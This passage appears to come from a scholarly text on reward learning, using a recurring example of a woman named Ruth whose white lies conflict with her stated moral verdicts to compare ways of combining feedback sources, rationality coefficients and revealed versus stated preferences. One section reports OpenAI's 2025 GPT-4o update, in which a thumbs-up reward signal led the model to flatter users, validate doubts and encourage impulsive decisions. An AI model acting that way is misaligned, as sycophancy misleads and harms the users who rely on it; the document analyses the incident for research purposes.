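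Even the words-only version showed the language model what the correction had changed, so it didn't test language alone. The full method also risks counting the correction twice, because the language model's estimate already draws on the correction and the update then adds it again.

### Averages, weights and training in stages

An observer could fit one model to Ruth's conduct and another to her verdicts, then average the results instead of doing the joint calculation. Averaging the probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95 gives 0.49. With ten times as much conduct, the average falls only to 0.48, while the joint estimate falls almost to zero. Averaging keeps the conduct from swamping the verdicts, but it gives both estimates equal weight regardless of how much evidence supports each. A single offhand remark from Ruth in favor of honesty would have as much influence as a lifetime of conduct.

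In practice, researchers usually average the rewards, but reward functions have no common unit. If a model trained on ratings produces numbers in the tens and a model trained on comparisons produces numbers near 1, the average will mostly follow the ratings.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback, then tried averaging the models. They also tried giving less weight to models whose predictions were less certain. The average matched the best single kind of feedback on a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, but on one in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, it did no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Their preliminary tests suggested that using only some of the six kinds would work better than using all of them.

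Another approach is to train one model on all the data and choose by hand how much weight each source gets. Training usually minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. If the loss for each source is the negative logarithm of its likelihood, adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. A designer who doubles the loss for verdicts therefore counts every verdict twice. In the white-lie example, this changes the log-odds from −1 to +2 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.88.

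*MAVRL* presents joint inference as a way to avoid setting weights by hand. It gives the example of one demonstration and 25 comparisons, for which any hand-set weights would generally be arbitrary, and argues that the likelihoods should determine how much each source counts. But the likelihoods contain their own assumptions. Doubling β for Ruth's verdicts has exactly the same effect on her log-odds as doubling their weight. Unlike a weight in a loss function, though, β describes how often people's choices depart from their values, so evidence can count against it.

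Researchers also train models in stages, first on demonstrations and then on comparisons, but a model may forget what it learned from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues avoid this by turning both kinds of feedback into rankings and using them together throughout. A comparison ranks one piece of behavior above another. A successful demonstration ranks above anything the learner does, and a failed one ranks below it. They then treat each ranked item as a choice from a set containing itself and everything ranked lower.

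On four simulated tasks, this method outperformed both training in stages and an earlier method for combining demonstrations with comparisons. Successful demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on a third, and a mix that included failed demonstrations on the fourth. Brown and colleagues generated the feedback from known rewards, so they always knew which demonstrations were good. With Ruth, somebody would have to decide whether her thank-you was a successful demonstration. If it counts as a success, it ranks above any honest reply the learner could produce. Counting it as a failure means somebody has already used a verdict to decide how to interpret her conduct.

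### Four kinds of feedback in one model

*MAVRL* puts the product into practice with comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Each has its own likelihood.

| Feedback | Probability of what the person did |
|---|---|
| Preferring path 1 to path 2 | exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) |
| Demonstrating a path | The product, over its steps, of exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)) |
| Giving a rating of k | F(uₖ − R) − F(uₖ₋₁ − R) |
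| Stopping at time t | h(t) times the product of (1 − h) for all earlier times |

R is the total reward of a path, and Q(a) is the best long-run reward available after taking action a. The sum for demonstrations covers every action b the person could have taken at that step. For ratings, F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the u's are the cutoffs between adjacent ratings. The cutoffs needn't be evenly spaced, so going from 2 to 3 can take a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 4. For stops, h(t) = 1 − exp(−λG) is the chance that the person intervenes at time t if they haven't already. G is the regret accumulated so far, with older mistakes counting for less, and λ measures how unforgiving the person is.

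The exact posterior usually takes too much computation to find, so the method approximates it. A neural network gives a mean and a variance for the reward of each situation, and training adjusts the network to make all the feedback probable while keeping these estimates close to the prior. A second network estimates the long-run rewards needed to interpret demonstrations and stops. On small grids this took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for a standard way of approximating the posterior.

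To test a learned reward function, the researchers trained a new agent on it and scored the agent by the true rewards. A score of 0 matches random behavior, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true rewards. The table gives average scores for four of the six tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Separate models, averaged | All four, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
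| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 93.5 |

The joint model beat averaging on all four tasks. On the grids, it also beat each kind of feedback used alone, but in the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone did better than the joint model. On the two tasks not shown, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, the joint model scored 100.0 and 97.9, but most kinds of feedback did about as well alone.

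The joint model also had more feedback, since it received everything the single-source models received separately. With the total amount of feedback held fixed, its lead on the grids disappeared. It scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3, while the best single sources scored 61.6, 70.0 and 74.5. Some smaller combinations still did well. Demonstrations and ratings together, for example, scored 99.1 on the cliff grid. Combining sources can therefore help even without extra data, but using every available source can leave too little data from each when the total is small.

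Another experiment tested what happens when one source is much less reliable than the model assumes. For example, simulated people made comparisons almost at random, with a β of 0.01, while the model assumed 5. When the researchers corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops in this way, the combined model kept at least 90 percent of its performance on all three grids. Models that relied on a single corrupted source sometimes kept as little as 10 percent.

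Corrupting the demonstrations did far more damage. The combined model kept only 38 percent of its performance on the cliff grid and 50 percent on the grid with sparse rewards, though it kept 77 percent on the grid with traps. On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, corrupting all four sources did no more harm than corrupting the demonstrations alone.

This is surprising because each grid model had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. It probably happened because the model assumed a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1. The model therefore treated every nearly random step as a deliberate choice over all the alternatives. A source can dominate the result because it supplies a lot of data, as Ruth's conduct did, or because the model overestimates the reliability of a small amount of data.

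All of this feedback was simulated, and none of it was about moral questions. The errors in the corrupted sources were also largely unrelated, so good evidence from one source could make up for errors in another. Ruth's lies all lean the same way, so they don't look like noise, and her verdicts lean the opposite way.

### Thumbs-up in ChatGPT

Commercial AI systems also combine several signals, and adding a new one can upset the balance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28.

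OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Which signals are used and how they are weighted shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

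The new signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of each change separately. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Tuning signals one at a time can miss problems because each signal's influence depends on what it is combined with.

The checks before release counted the same kind of evidence twice. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, but if users reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will also look better when tested with the same kind of rating. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

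Multiplying likelihoods instead of setting the weights by hand would not have been enough to prevent this. A million people might give a thumbs-up partly because an answer flatters them, as Ruth's friend would have done every year for "I love it." Their ratings would then share a bias, so they would not be a million independent observations of the answer's quality. A model that multiplied their likelihoods as if they were independent would become more and more certain that flattery is good.

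## Setting how reliable each source is

The calculation that gave a 27 percent chance that honesty matters more to Ruth than ease used a β of 1 for everything she did and said. This assumes that her opinions and her thank-yous follow her values equally closely. An observer could argue for a higher β for her opinions, because she gives them calmly, with no friend waiting for an answer. But she also gives up nothing by stating an opinion, which could be a reason to set the higher β for her conduct instead.

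The two coefficients are βv for verdicts and βc for conduct. Ruth gave three verdicts for honesty, but she told six lies and two truths, a surplus of four lies. The log-odds that honesty matters more are therefore 3βv − 4βc.

| β for verdicts | β for conduct | Log-odds | Probability that honesty matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +4 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −6.5 | 0.0015 |

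The answer changes when βv passes 4/3 of βc. If the observer sets βv 25 percent above βc, they will conclude that Ruth probably cares more about ease, but if they set it 50 percent above, they will conclude that she probably cares more about honesty. Probably no one could choose between those two settings by intuition.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work tended either to leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or to use one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

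### What one source can reveal

The choice formula multiplies β by the reward, so we can infer only their product from choices of one kind. Ruth told three lies for every truth. The formula gives that ratio whether she rates the lie 1.1 above the truth and has a β of 1, or rates it 0.11 above and has a β of 10. Watching her on more birthdays won't tell us whether she has a strong preference that she follows carelessly or a weak one that she follows carefully.

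To separate rationality from the size of the rewards, the observer has to fix that size some other way. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers both the rewards and the rationality of players in competitive games by assuming that the overall size of the reward weights is known. If the assumed size is wrong, the method still recovers how much each feature matters relative to the others.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) develops a less arbitrary method, which uses lotteries. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. A lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, is then worth 0.6, and one with a 50 percent chance is worth 0.5. Everyone should prefer the first by 0.1, so we can infer β from how often a person picks it. With more than two possible outcomes, the lotteries also have to vary enough to show what each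 outcome is worth.

Another approach adds questions with absolute answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each AI response as a bell curve and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the level or scale of these values. Its method also uses the probability that a response clears each of two known thresholds. If a response has a 50 percent chance of clearing 3 and an 84 percent chance of clearing 2, its average must be 3 and its standard deviation 1. The threshold answers serve as an anchor, a signal that the observer assumes has a known relation to what people value and uses to interpret the rest. The method depends heavily on that assumption. If Ruth told an observer which lies are "acceptable" and which are "kind", the observer would still have to know where those words fall on her scale.

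A person may also have a default, an answer they lean toward whatever its merits. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of a choice as attention times the difference in reward, plus the default, and proves that comparisons cannot separate the three. Ruth might rate the truth 1 above the lie but give the choice half her attention and have a default of 1.6 toward saying "I love it." Her log-odds of telling the truth are then 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, or about three lies for every truth. They would be the same if she gave the choice her full attention, had no default, and rated the lie 1.1 above the truth. A prior can favor one of these explanations, but her choices on the birthdays can't show whether it is the right one.

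### Two sources give a ratio

Two sources can reveal more about reliability than one can, provided they reflect the same reward. Suppose shopkeepers sometimes give Ruth too much change. She returns it 73 percent of the time, and when asked about such cases, she judges 88 percent of the time that the customer should return it. These percentages correspond to log-odds of about 1 and 2. If the same difference in reward, d, produces both, then βc × d = 1 and βv × d = 2, so βv is twice βc whatever d is. The observer still doesn't know either coefficient, but the ratio is enough to determine the sign of Ruth's log-odds of 3βv − 4βc, which changes where βv/βc = 4/3.

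*Relatively Rational* uses this idea to estimate how reliable several trainers are relative to one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. If the sources overlap enough in what they compare, the data determine every reward and every source's coefficient, except that the probabilities would stay the same if we added a constant to all the rewards, or multiplied all the rewards by some factor and divided all the coefficients by it.

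That factor can be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. In the shop this makes no practical difference, since Ruth's acts and verdicts favor the same option and nobody would suppose that both run against her values. It matters with the scarves, where her acts favor the lie and her verdicts favor the truth. If both coefficients are positive, no single difference in reward can produce both patterns. If the model allows negative coefficients, two explanations fit equally well: Ruth values honesty and her conduct systematically runs against it, or she values ease and her opinions systematically run against that.

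Hosseini and colleagues break such ties with what they call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". Their method is meant to learn from a group of experts that may include some who reliably prefer the worse option, and to reverse those experts' answers instead of discarding them. Training starts with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every expert, so the first steps follow whichever side has more members. In simulations with ten experts, the method found the right direction about 99 percent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when the two were equal in number, and learned the reversed reward when the adversaries were in the majority.

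Ruth's conduct and her verdicts disagree, and with one source on each side there is no majority. An observer could create one by splitting her conduct into birthdays, haircuts and first novels, or her verdicts into ratings, praise and principles, but then the conclusion about her values would depend on how the observer divided the evidence.

Forbidding negative coefficients doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the observer considers each possibility for what Ruth values most and finds the coefficients that best fit the data under it. If honesty matters more to her, the best fit treats her conduct as random and her verdicts as free of error. If ease matters more, the best fit treats her verdicts as random and gives her conduct a β of 1.1. The evidence is 2.8 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. But with ten times as much conduct in the same proportions, it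 is about 4,400 times as probable under the second as under the first. In both cases the best fit treats one source as noise, and which source that is depends largely on the amount of data.

### How economists pool words and choices

Transport economists faced this problem decades ago. They call actual choices revealed preferences and answers to hypothetical questions stated preferences. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Ben-Akiva and Morikawa fitted one model to what commuters did and what they said they would do. They found that stated intentions helped predict behavior once the model corrected for their biases and errors.

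Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to a rail operator that wanted to run more trains with high-grade cars. Only four of the 26 daily trains had them, and those were always full, so past trips couldn't show how many people would switch to rail if more were added. So the researchers asked bus and car passengers how they would travel if the number of such trains rose to 13 a day, or if rail journeys became shorter.

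The model gives each way of traveling two values, one for actual trips and one for hypothetical ones:

value in actual trips = b·x + a·w + noise

value in stated answers = b·x + g·z + noise

Here x stands for features such as time and cost, and b, which appears in both lines, is the weight people give them. The terms w and z cover whatever affects only one source, including any bias in the stated answers. The scale ratio μ, which allows the two sources to differ in noise, is the β for stated answers divided by the β for actual trips, so a value below 1 means the answers are noisier. Only the product of μ and the weights can be estimated from the stated answers alone, just as only a product can be estimated from Ruth's birthdays.

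Morikawa and colleagues estimated μ at 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so they had no clear evidence that hypothetical answers were noisier than real trips. The combined model predicted that more high-grade trains would add about 289,000 rail trips a year.

All this assumes that the two sources differ in noise and not in tastes. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere introduced what became a standard test of that assumption. If only the noise differs, every weight in one source should be the same multiple of the matching weight in the other. The test compares two separate models, one per source, with a pooled model that has shared weights and a scale ratio. If pooling makes the fit worse by more than chance can explain, the sources differ in tastes, and one ratio cannot account for the difference. Otherwise, a second step tests whether the ratio differs from 1.

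The rail data suggest that the test is worth running. Business travelers' actual trips imply that they would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, while their stated answers imply about 400 yen. A difference in noise can't explain this gap, because it multiplies the weights for time and cost equally and so cancels when one is divided by the other. Both figures are rough, since neither of the weights on travel time was statistically significant.

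Morikawa and colleagues also report how well each model fits, which is enough to carry out the first step. The separate models have a combined log-likelihood of −420.4, and the pooled model, with three fewer adjustable numbers, has one of −427.6. If the travelers' trade-offs were the same in both sources, a drop that large would occur only about once in 400 tries. This somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the test treats the answers as independent even though each passenger answered several hypothetical questions. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the stated and actual choices shared one set of weights, even for choices about trains, where people have little reason to present themselves as better than they are.

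Ruth would fail such a test because her acts and verdicts rank lying and telling the truth in opposite orders, and no positive ratio turns one order into the other.

### Calibrating on a known reward

If the observer already knew what someone was trying to achieve, estimating β would be easy. Ghosal and colleagues propose a calibration stage based on this. They give a person a reward function, ask for feedback according to it, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable:

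β̂ = the β that maximizes β · r(c) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′))

This is the logarithm of the choice formula, with r as the assigned reward function and β as the only unknown. The robot then keeps its estimate of β when it learns an unknown reward function.

They tried this in simulation on a ten-by-ten grid of colored squares, where a reward function sets the value of each of four colors. The robot received five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration functions, then five more for the unknown one. When the simulated people chose more randomly than a β of 1 implies, the robot behaved much better with the fitted β than with the default of 1, and about as well as with the true β. When they chose less randomly than that, using the default did little harm.

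Three short proofs help explain the asymmetry. If a person never errs, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of their choices, no matter how low the assumed β is. A higher β concentrates the posterior on fewer candidates, so the robot becomes more confident. When a person does err, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose Ruth rates honesty 1 point above ease but tells one lie. Under her real values, the lie has a probability of 27 percent if the assumed β is 1 but only about one in 22,000 if it is 10, so at 10 a single lie would nearly rule out her real values.

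Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available. This is sound advice for one source, but it can backfire with two, because guessing low for only one of them makes the other seem more reliable by comparison. Halving both of Ruth's coefficients moves the probability that honesty matters more to her from 0.27 to 0.38, which is more cautious but still below 0.5. Halving only the coefficient for conduct moves it from 0.27 to 0.73.

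Real people don't err at random, so the researchers also simulated three systematic biases in demonstrations. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards. People with an extremal bias cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with myopia and the extremal bias. When people had both of these biases, the robot lost 37 percent of the achievable improvement over random behavior with the default β, 11 percent with a fitted β, and 5 percent with an exact model of the biases.

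Fitting β didn't help with the optimism bias. The best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on one was of little use for the next. At some strong settings of the bias, every candidate fitted the behavior about equally badly, so the right one didn't stand out. Under extreme myopia, every candidate fitted about equally well, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the robot has found the right reward function.

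β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. Demonstrations were most informative when people were highly reliable, but comparisons overtook them when people were careless, even with the same β for both. Someone giving a demonstration can do almost anything, and a careless person will often do something that reveals little, whereas a comparison can confine them to two telling options.

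Seven people aged 21 to 58 then each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers used four of the functions to estimate β and the fifth to test it. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped especially when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The researchers had made the controls slippery to make demonstrating hard, so the study shows that calibration can detect a difference in reliability but not that such a difference is typical outside the lab.

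Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method's main limitation is that it assumes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. This is easy when it only means telling a volunteer that blue squares are worth more than red ones. They note that one could instead fit β to choices made for an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards, but the observer would once more be estimating the product of β and the reward.

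### Scoring by prediction

Another way to compare sources is by how well each one predicts, which doesn't require assigning anyone a reward function. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, the AI system scored 74 percent using a participant's choices, 71 percent using their instructions, and 65 percent with no information about them, so the choices added only nine points and the instructions six.

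Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were difficult, or if they came from the questions designed to reveal known quirks in how people handle risk. Two easy choices brought the system only to 68 percent, presumably because nearly everybody answers an easy question the same way. Ruth's acts also differ in how much they reveal about her. If she tells the truth about the time of the next train, an observer learns almost nothing about her, because she would do the same if she cared only for ease.

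The AI-written instructions that predicted about as well as choices averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the longer instructions from the choices themselves, so they weren't independent evidence of what the participants wanted. Instructions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own, which suggests that predictive accuracy depends a good deal on which model summarizes the choices.

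The gap also varied with how regular a person's choices were. Some people prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair divides every chance in the first by four, so nobody should switch under the standard theory of choice under risk. Ellis and Huang found no significant difference between the sources among participants who showed no such reversals. Each additional reversal cut the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and of predictions from choices by 2.6. Perhaps people with complicated preferences can act on them more easily than they can describe them. If so, a single β for "statements" would be too high for some people and too low for others.

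The AI systems in the experiment also gave participants' choices and instructions weights that nobody had set. For about a quarter of questions, a participant's choices and instructions led to opposite predictions. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67 percent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Ellis and Huang think differences in training may be responsible. If Ruth gave two assistants the same diary and the same list of principles, one might be more inclined than the other to let her principles override her diary.

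### No known morality to calibrate on

If sources are rated by how well they predict, the choice of what to predict can decide in advance which one scores higher. Suppose Ruth keeps lying on three birthdays out of four and calls it wrong every time. An observer who relies on her conduct and always predicts the lie will be right about 75 percent of her later acts, while one who relies on her verdicts and always predicts the truth will be right about 25 percent. If the test is her later verdicts instead, the scores are 0 and 100 percent. Each source is better at predicting more of its own kind of data, and a larger sample would only make both results more certain.

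The right test is obvious for some purposes. When Morikawa and colleagues made forecasts, they dropped the stated-answer side of their model "because our concern is actual behavior". A rail operator has to provide seats for the people who turn up, regardless of what they think they ought to do. For these economists, correcting the bias in stated intentions meant bringing them into line with behavior. An assistant that drafts Ruth's thank-you notes has no such obvious target, since she might want help being tactful or help being braver. Ellis and Huang used participants' later choices as the benchmark and took care not to tell them, so that nobody would choose just to make the predictions come true. But they point out that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because people want to look good.

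Ghosal and colleagues' calibration would avoid this problem if an experimenter could assign Ruth a morality the way one assigns values to colored squares. She could play someone who puts honesty first, but that would test how well she follows a part, without the friend's hopeful face or the twenty years of friendship that make the real occasion difficult. The problem with optimism is another reason for caution, since a β that suits one reward function may not suit another.

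Calibrating instead on moral questions with uncontroversial answers wouldn't show whether Ruth's opinions or her acts are the better guide to her values about scarves. She will say that it is wrong to rob a pensioner, and she has never robbed one, so both sources would score perfectly. They would do so even if her β were low, because the difference in reward is so large that almost anyone gets such questions right.

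### Consistency and agreement as substitutes

Without a known answer, an observer can at least check whether a source is consistent. If Ruth condemns a lie on Monday and approves the same lie on Thursday, and her values haven't changed, at least one verdict is a poor guide to them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this for judgments about who should receive a kidney. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients, who differed in traits such as years on the waiting list, drinking habits and number of children. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the pair.

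In the choice formula, β times the reward difference is about 2.8 for someone who gives their usual answer 94 percent of the time, and about 1.4 for someone who does so 80 percent of the time. The lower figure can come from a smaller reward difference rather than a less reliable judge, since people changed their answers most when they saw the two patients as close. The pairs that divided participants from one another were also those on which individuals wavered. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier study that repeated kidney cases over as many as ten sessions, had found the same pattern. An observer comparing the consistency of Ruth's verdicts with that of her conduct would therefore need both on the same cases. Otherwise, the source with the easier cases would look more reliable.

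People can also change their answers for good reasons. Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers more trustworthy, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones more trustworthy. The choices alone couldn't show which explanation was right. If Ruth came to disapprove of white lies after thinking about them for a year, a model that treated the change as noise would lower the β for her verdicts, even though the change came from reflection.

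A source that keeps contradicting itself can't be a precise guide to fixed values, but a perfectly consistent source may still be wrong about them. Ruth's three verdicts agree perfectly, but they would also agree if she were reciting a slogan. If she had lied on all eight birthdays, her conduct would have been just as consistent, and the best-fitting β would have been infinite. That β would measure how closely her acts follow some motive, which might be her values or might be a dread of awkward silences.

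Agreement between different measures is a stronger check, because repeating a slogan to a friend doesn't usually change what the friend has seen. Suppose researchers measure how much each of many people values honesty by their conduct, their verdicts and a close friend's report. If the errors in the three measures are unrelated, the correlation between any two measures equals the product of their correlations with how much people actually value honesty. Suppose the correlations are 0.20 between conduct and verdicts, 0.40 between conduct and friends' reports, and 0.32 between verdicts and friends' reports. Then the correlation with how much people value honesty is 0.5 for conduct, 0.4 for verdicts and 0.8 for friends' reports. The researchers can estimate the reliability of all three measures this way without knowing how much anyone values honesty.

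But friends mostly judge people by what they do, so their reports share some of the errors in conduct. If those shared errors raised the correlation between conduct and friends' reports from 0.40 to 0.60, the same arithmetic would give conduct 0.61 and verdicts 0.33, even though each was still as good a guide to people's values as before.

The method is most fragile when conduct and verdicts are uncorrelated, which is just when an observer would want it. Some research on parents who lie to their children found that those most committed to teaching honesty lied as much as the rest. If conduct and verdicts are uncorrelated and their errors are unrelated, at least one of the two must have no correlation with the hidden value, and the method will rate whichever one the third measure resembles as more reliable. Reports from friends who have watched Ruth open her presents would favor her conduct,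 while a diary of her regrets would favor her verdicts.

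## Explaining a gap that does not average out

Under the choice formula, every departure from a person's values is a random slip. With a positive β, people sometimes pick the option they value less, but never more than half the time. An observer who relies on the formula will therefore conclude that a person places more value on the option they choose more often.

Suppose Ruth cares more about honesty than ease, but lies on three birthdays out of four because she can't bear to disappoint her friend. With β at 1, the observer puts the probability that honesty matters more to her at 2 percent after eight birthdays, and at about four in a billion billion after eighty. The extra data have made the observer nearly certain of something false. A lower β only delays this. At 0.1, the observer needs ten times as many birthdays to become equally certain.

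*Human irrationality* (2021) compares two simulated robots, one that knows what kind of irrational person it is watching and one that assumes everyone is noisily rational. Using the wrong model did far more harm than any irrationality the robot knew about. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one is too far away to notice. A noisily rational person would do that only if the nearby reward were not much worse, so the second robot overrates the nearby reward.

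Two signs suggest that noise isn't the whole explanation. First, a person may tend to choose one option and judge the opposite one right, as Ruth does, which no pair of positive coefficients can explain. Second, the gap may change with the circumstances. If Ruth tells the truth by letter and lies at parties, or condemns white lies more firmly when her mother is listening, something other than chance is affecting what she does or says. The people YouGov surveyed, who expected to be far more candid about a friend's drinking than about a friend's presents, may also have been responding to what they stood to lose by being honest.

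Such a pattern still doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how people tell biases from values, compares three situations that could change a buyer's offer for a product. In the first, the buyer hears an irrelevant high number and offers more, which is called anchoring. In the second, the seller compliments or insults the buyer, and in the third, the seller does so while the exchange is broadcast to the world. The offer might change by the same amount each time, yet the essay calls the response to the number a bias and the response to the broadcast perfectly rational, with the response to a private compliment somewhere in between. Similarly, the guests at Ruth's party may be distorting her conduct, or she may be right to care about embarrassing a friend in front of them.

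### Adding temptation and approval

A fuller model gives each source its own bias. Let v be how much more Ruth values the honest option than the easy one, with β at 1 for both sources. Then

log-odds of an honest act = v + t

log-odds of a verdict for honesty = v + a

The term t is the effect of temptation or cost and is negative when it favors the lie. The term a is the effect of wanting approval and is positive when it favors praising honesty.

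Suppose Ruth tells the truth on a quarter of birthdays and favors honesty in 90 percent of her verdicts. Her log-odds of honesty are −1.1 for acts and 2.2 for verdicts. The model can fit both figures exactly in more than one way.

| Value of honesty (v) | Temptation (t) | Approval (a) | What Ruth would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | −3.3 | 0 | She means what she says and gives in to temptation |
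| −1.1 | 0 | 3.3 | She does what she values and talks to please |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | 1.7 | Her acts and her words are both biased |
| 3.2 | −4.3 | −1.0 | She cares about honesty even more than she admits |

Adding any amount k to v and subtracting it from both t and a changes no prediction about what Ruth will do or say. The log-odds of an honest act are still (v + k) + (t − k) = v + t, and the log-odds of a verdict for honesty are still (v + k) + (a − k) = v + a. The data therefore determine only the size of the gap, a − t, which is 3.3 in every row of the table.

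A prior makes it possible to estimate v, but the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the observer expects each of the three terms to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Even with unlimited data, the best estimate of v is 0.37, with a standard deviation of 1.15. If the observer thinks temptation is likely to be the larger bias and doubles the standard deviation for t, the estimate rises to 0.86. Doubling the standard deviation for a instead lowers the estimate to −0.24, which would mean that Ruth values ease more. The scale-ratio test that economists use can show that the two sources disagree, but not which of them is biased.

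### What would separate the terms

The observer can make progress by finding situations where one of the biases is weaker. Suppose Ruth tells the truth 27 percent of the time in front of four guests and 50 percent of the time in front of two. Her log-odds of telling the truth are −1 and 0, so each guest seems to lower them by 0.5. If that pattern continues, her log-odds will be 1 when she is alone with her friend, and she will tell the truth 73 percent of the time. This estimate removes the temptation to lie that comes from the guests, but still includes the temptation that comes from her friend's hopeful face.

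Anonymous verdicts can do the same for approval. Suppose Ruth favors honesty in 88 percent of her answers to an anonymous survey, which gives log-odds of 2. If anonymity removed all of a, v would be 2. But some of a may remain, because Ruth knows how she answered and may want to think well of herself.

Together, these two results put bounds on v if any remaining temptation favors lying and any remaining wish for approval favors praising honesty. Temptation can then only have lowered the figure from Ruth's conduct, so v is at least 1. The wish for approval can only have raised the figure from her verdicts, so v is at most 2. The observer still doesn't know v exactly but can conclude that honesty matters more to Ruth than ease. The original data, with a range from −1.1 to 2.2, did not support that conclusion. If the two figures had agreed, they would have fixed v exactly under the same assumption.

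The observer could also look for cases with nothing at stake. For example, Ruth might win a scarf in a shop's prize draw and then get an anonymous form asking whether she likes it. A lie would gain her nothing, so t should be close to zero. But she may value honesty because friends have to be able to trust each other, in which case her answer to a shop measures a different v.

The last option is to make a normative assumption, for example that what Ruth says about herself in private, after a night's sleep, expresses her values. This has to be assumed because an experiment can show that privacy and sleep change her answers, but not that the changed answers are the ones that express her values.

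### Why simplicity does not help

When two scientific theories fit the data equally well, people usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether favoring the simpler explanation could also separate a person's values from their irrationality.

They describe a person with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behavior and contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness. The policy π is the person's behavior in every possible situation, so π = p(R). They then assume that the observer knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

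Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any R there is a planner that produces π whatever its input. An assistant with no further assumptions therefore can't limit the harm it might do. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

One might expect simplicity to rule out the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. The table applies their argument to Ruth.

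| What Ruth wants | How she turns it into behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed script that happens to contain the lies |
| At each moment, to do exactly what she does | She takes whatever is most rewarding right now |
| At each moment, to avoid what she does | She takes whatever is least rewarding right now |
| Honesty, among much else | She gives way when a friend is watching |
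| The reverse of all that | She reverses every reward and then plans as in the row above |

All five explanations predict the same behavior. Ruth's policy can be computed from any of them, so none can be much shorter to describe than the policy itself. The first three are close to that minimum because they need only the policy and a line or two of code. The fifth is only a couple of minus signs longer than the fourth, and it gives Ruth exactly the opposite values.

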